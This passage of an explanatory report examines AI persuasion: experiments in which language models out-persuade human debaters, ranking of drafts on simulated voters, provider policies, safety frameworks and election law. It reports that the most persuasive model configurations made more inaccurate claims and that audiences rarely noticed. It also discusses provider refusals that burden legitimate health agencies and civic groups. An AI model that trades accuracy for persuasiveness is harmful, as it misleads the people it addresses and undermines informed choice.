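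These figures assume that the errors are random. If the simulator consistently rates highly something that people dislike, a longer search can make the message worse. Chen's simulated customers were much more receptive to a sales pitch than real ones, so a sales agent trained on them would learn to start pitching too early. Similarly, if simulated readers are too charitable, a loop could settle on an apology that real customers find insincere.

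Rewriting the winning draft until a second model also rates it highly would remove some of these mistakes, but different models make many of the same ones. A better check is to test the winning draft against the original on a few hundred people who were not involved in writing or selecting it.

The mismatch between simulator and audience would largely disappear if the audience were itself an AI assistant. El and Zou suggest that shoppers may leave more of their buying to such assistants. If a seller trained against a similar assistant, anything that fooled it would probably fool the shopper's assistant too.

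### How much forecasting adds to persuasion

The best measurement comes from experiments in which a model forecast its audience's reaction before every reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. It appeared in *Science* that December, but the figures here are from the preprint.

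The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the fine-tuned forecaster picked which one to send. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure, except that their forecaster was not trained on real changes of opinion.

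The table compares the benefit of forecasting with that of other changes, in percentage points of agreement:

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies by forecast, two Llama models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (estimated) | 1.59 |
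| Choosing replies by forecast, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Forecasting raised the effect of the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. That matters because anyone can run a small open model without a company's safeguards. The leading commercial models gained little. The researchers suspect these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose between. That would mean a smaller σ in the formula for the real gain. They also think choosing among replies written with different strategies would have helped more.

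Detailed knowledge of the individual helped even less. It included people's starting opinions, their reasons for them and nine facts about their demographics and politics, and no way of using it added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the fear that a campaign with a digital twin of every voter would become irresistible, though a twin built from much richer data might add more.

Forecasting the effect of a new reply helped more than training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations. The imitation training added only 0.26 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

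### Persuading without forecasting

Persuading people and predicting what will persuade them are different skills. Broockman and colleagues tested political practitioners who wrote messages for a living but could hardly predict which ones worked. In the test of vaccine posts, by contrast, GPT-4 predicted the effects of messages it had not written. A model's forecasting accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive it is.

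Early comparisons found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the twelve tested a single written message, whereas models seem to gain most from conversation. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

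Newer models are clearly more persuasive than people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders. Each persuader chatted by text with a stranger about a British policy. The models moved opinions by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions.

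The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The models did all this without a separate program to forecast reactions. Their advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

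Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more real money than human canvassers in another experiment, where people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude increased them by 21.3 pence. Because the sums were small and the participants had agreed to take part in a study, the result may not apply to larger gifts or to people who would ignore the message.

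Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### Readers don't filter out false claims

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate, so choosing messages by audience reaction may not steer a model away from false claims. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate from 78% to 62%. Choosing the Llama models' replies by forecast reaction cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, nearly 30% of claims were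 inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model under pressure to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a persuader who checks facts may lose little by replacing false claims with true ones, provided there are enough.

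Audiences' reactions give persuaders little reason to be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated as strongly as true ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

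Replacing El and Zou's personas with real readers would therefore not necessarily stop the loop from selecting false messages. Neither audience could compare the message with its source, so the personas had no way to notice invented claims, and real readers did little better. The person running the loop has to check each draft against the facts before scoring it, because a false draft may well get the highest score.

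## What rules and safeguards apply?

Most existing rules on campaign advertisements concern what the finished message says, who paid for it or whom it targets, and very few concern how the campaign chose it. For example, a campaign might rank 1,000 versions of an advertisement on simulated voters and run the one with the highest score, and voters would never learn about the other 999. Limits on this practice could come from the model's provider, the firm that sells the simulation, the campaign itself, the platform that carries the advertisement, or the rules on using voters' data.

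### What model companies let campaigns do

OpenAI has the strictest campaigning policy of the three leading American developers. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November forbids customers to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or use OpenAI's models for political campaigning or lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, not only official campaigns.

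A campaign may still use the models to edit a speech, summarise polls, analyse data or brainstorm slogans that someone will deliver. It may not use them to work out which audience should get which message, or to write campaign emails or personalise advertisements, even if a person reviews each one.

Neither list mentions ranking drafts. If the campaign's staff write all 1,000 versions and the model only scores them, the campaign could argue that this is internal analysis. The argument gets weaker if the model also rewrites the top-scoring draft, because OpenAI prohibits any workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". It fails if the campaign ranks the drafts separately for young renters and retired homeowners and sends each group the draft that scored highest for that group.

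Another clause could affect campaigns that train their own models. Customers may not use OpenAI models to supply scores, rankings or preferences for training a model intended as an alternative to OpenAI's. El and Zou did something close to this when they trained two open models on choices made by personas that GPT-4o-mini played. A campaign's right to do the same would depend on whether its message-writing model counted as an alternative to OpenAI's. OpenAI says it is concerned that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

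Anthropic and Google have narrower bans. Anthropic used to prohibit campaign content broadly, but in September 2025 it limited the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy bars deceptive claims about democratic processes but not campaigning in general. Under those terms, a campaign could probably use either company's model to rank 1,000 truthful drafts.

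All these policies depend on the provider noticing a violation. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes teams that look for covert influence operations and can close accounts. A campaign that posts thousands of fake comments leaves public traces for them to find. A request to score a paragraph as a 52-year-old suburban voter would is harder to notice, because it looks like ordinary market research and may not mention an election.

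### Manipulation in the companies' safety frameworks

Usage policies set out what customers may do. AI companies also have safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they will test for and the precautions they will take before releasing a model.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's reasons, which were that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. It also quoted a safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because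 persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than, say, help with a chemical weapon. The point about testing is fair, but terms of service only work against customers whose misuse the company can see.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject to meet European and Californian requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four serious risks. The framework describes tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

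In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model at such a level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still includes it.

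Google DeepMind (2026) also calls this level exploratory, but it has a way to measure manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign each person to a condition without AI or to a model with or without explicit steering, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. This is a sensible test of a model that talks to people, but it would not measure how well a model picks the best of 1,000 drafts.

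Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion, which Anthropic has handled mainly through its usage policy.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A regulator must prove that the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The regulator must also prove that this leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

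A truthful advertisement about hospital waiting times would not meet these conditions, even if it beat 999 other drafts. It may change votes, but it does so by giving voters a reason. If the winning draft gave the wrong polling date, the deception would be clear, but the regulator would still have to show that an AI system had deployed it and that losing a vote was a significant harm. Campaign records showing that staff chose the draft because simulated opponents stayed at home would be strong evidence of its purpose.

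The Act also has a "high-risk" category, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight instead of a ban. It includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but exempts those whose output voters don't directly encounter, such as tools for organising a campaign. A program that only scores drafts could well qualify for the exemption, since voters never see the scores, but one that also writes the advertisement probably couldn't. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

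Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess and reduce four large-scale risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The code could lead a developer to watch for influence operations, but it doesn't bind a campaign that uses the model.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label, and a notice must give details such as who paid and which election the advertisement concerns. A campaign may use personal data to target online advertisements only if voters provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. A campaign that tests drafts on simulated voters and then shows everyone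 the same one is not targeting anyone. It must still label the advertisement but does not have to disclose the rejected drafts. The targeting rules would apply if it used real voters' profiles to decide which draft to show them.

Platforms may refuse the advertisement. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU when the regulation took effect, and OpenAI doesn't accept political advertisements anywhere on its platform. Refusing political advertisements blocks honest ones as well as manipulative ones, and it doesn't stop a campaign from using the winning draft in a speech or leaflet.

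### American law

No federal law in the United States specifically restricts testing political messages on simulated voters, and such a law would be hard to defend because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. Existing laws do restrict some ways a campaign might use the results. Fraud is illegal regardless of how its wording was chosen, and many states restrict deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of candidates near an election. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. None of these rules would prohibit a truthful written message chosen because it did best with simulated voters.

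California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident as examples. One campaign's advertisement would fall far below that threshold, and influence operations usually cause harm through many small effects that nobody could trace to a single incident.

Consumer law protects a campaign that buys simulated voters more than it protects real voters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate in tests on general text. A firm that made an equally unsupported accuracy claim about its simulated voters would run the same risk. The FTC's powers concern commerce, so they don't cover the campaign's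 claims about its opponent.

### What sellers and clients should disclose

Professional bodies fill part of this gap. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members who publish findings to disclose details including who paid, how they worded the questions and how they chose the participants. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, publishes 20 questions for buyers to ask about AI-based research services. These standards help clients question suppliers and journalists question published polls. They don't oblige a campaign to reveal a private ranking, and a seller that belongs to neither body can ignore them.

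Anyone reporting results from simulated respondents should disclose, above all, that no real people answered the questions. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an opinion piece for campaign professionals, Allen Porter (2026) argues that reasonable-sounding answers are the danger, since staff would notice ridiculous ones. Porter cites a comparison with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Of the relationships that researchers estimated from AI-generated answers, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. The results also changed after the model was updated. Clients therefore need the model's version and the date of the run, as well as a label saying the answers are simulated. Any accuracy figure should come with a description of the test that produced it.

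Public disclosure matters more when a politician cites the results. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the political communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then present the answer to the public as fact. Voters who hear that most people support a policy may come to see the policy as normal, even if those people were simulated.

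Simulating an audience can also raise privacy problems. A digital twin of a real voter contains personal data, though a persona invented from a few demographic traits need not. European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, so a party generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and campaigns there routinely buy and combine voter records. A provider's terms may be stricter than the law. OpenAI, for example, forbids profiling individuals to infer sensitive attributes.

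### When a party may rely on simulated voters

The most detailed rules for political parties come from *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026). They depend first on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to understand how voters form and defend their views in discussion, *Fake Plastic Voters* requires a focus group of real people, whatever the stakes. Simulated participants tend to agree too much, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. In the interview with Karpas, Novelli adds that simulated participants lack the silences and embarrassment that researchers learn so much from.

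If the party only wants to compare messages, what it needs depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do:

| Stakes | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | Making a rough shortlist of drafts | Invented personas or simulations based on voter data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Allocating staff, writing answers to common questions | Simulations based on voter data, with a human check where possible |
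| High stakes | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Simulations corrected with real people's answers, then live testing before anything runs |

Under these rules, the campaign may use simulated voters to cut 1,000 drafts to a shortlist, but it must test the winner on real people before running it as a paid advertisement. Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary party that has three messages. Simulated swing voters prefer message A and find C dull. In three live focus groups, B gets the strongest response, and people doubt A for reasons the simulation missed. The party chooses B, which it could not have done if it had tested only the simulation's favorite in the live groups. A campaign following this example should therefore test several of its top drafts on real people.

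Live focus groups may still be too weak a test for the last step. Three groups of six to ten people are enough to find out that a phrase is confusing or insulting, but too few to determine which of two good advertisements moves more votes. A simple experiment needs about 10,000 people per message to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, though fewer if the researchers also know how people intended to vote beforehand. Novelli and colleagues accept either focus groups or experiments, but for paid advertising only an experiment would answer the campaign's question.

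They also assume that simulations built from more data about real people are more trustworthy. That was true for two-hour interviews but barely true for the long questionnaires behind the Twin-2K-500 twins, so a party could take on the privacy risks of detailed voter files and gain little. Requiring a successful test on similar messages would be safer.

Even if simulations are accurate, party factions may keep running them until one supports what they already wanted, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". To guard against this, they propose that one team commission the simulation and another interpret it, that an internal critic be able to demand a new simulation or a human focus group, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses. The audits would be much more useful if parties kept every run on file, because an auditor who sees only the favourable run can't tell whether there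 were others.

Novelli and colleagues would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, using simulated voters to help discourage a group from voting, and refining disinformation on simulated focus groups. The second and third bans are easy to defend. The first is harder to apply, because swing voters may belong to another party's base and criticising an opponent's record is a normal part of an election. They acknowledge that no one enforces these bans. A party would have to adopt them, or a legislature write them into law.

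### Should providers refuse to simulate reactions to harmful messages?

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues proposed that companies providing language models restrict simulated tests of harmful messages, with exceptions for uses such as research and content moderation. They made the proposal after GPT-4 could identify which vaccine posts did most to discourage vaccination.

A model that refuses to write harmful text may still help someone pick the most harmful of 100 misleading posts they already have. Restricting such requests would close this gap without affecting nearly all ordinary audience simulation, because few people have a good reason to ask which of 100 lies about a vaccine would frighten parents most.

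Those few people include health agencies, however. A provider can't tell their requests from a propagandist's by reading the posts, so it has to check who is asking. OpenAI already grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules, after considering their safeguards and the proposed use. A large platform or university could go through such a process, but a county health department that has to respond quickly to a rumour might not have time.

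The people a restriction is meant to stop can also switch to an open-weight model. Prominent open-weight models also forecast experiments well, and no provider sees the requests when a model runs on the user's own computer. Suppose 1,000 customers ask a commercial model to rank false posts about vaccines, and 50 of them want to spread the worst ones. If the provider blocks all such requests and 40 of the 50 switch to an open model, the block stops 10 propagandists and hinders the other 950 customers. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the propagandists have the stronger reason to switch, and a small agency may not have the staff to run its own model.

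The political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give weaker support for the same conclusion. Forecasting helped the open Llama models most, and their developer can't supervise how people use them. But the forecaster was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so if the provider had refused to supply it, the persuader would have had to build a replacement.

Broad rules can also burden civic groups that deceive nobody. Under OpenAI's current policy, a dentists' association may not use OpenAI's models to write mass emails supporting a ballot measure to fluoridate the water, but a toothpaste company may use them to write mass advertising. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. A ban on simulating reactions to anything false or harmful could similarly burden public health agencies, which usually have to test a rumour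 together with its correction.

A narrower restriction would avoid much of this. Providers could refuse to rank messages when the user's stated aim is to deceive people or keep them from voting, and ask for identification only from customers who rank harmful posts in bulk. A health worker ranking five rumours could get an answer immediately, while someone ranking 5,000 would have to explain why. Determined propagandists would still use open models or split their requests among many accounts, so the restriction would slow down only the careless ones. Fraud law, election law and the platforms that carry the posts would have to deal with the rest.
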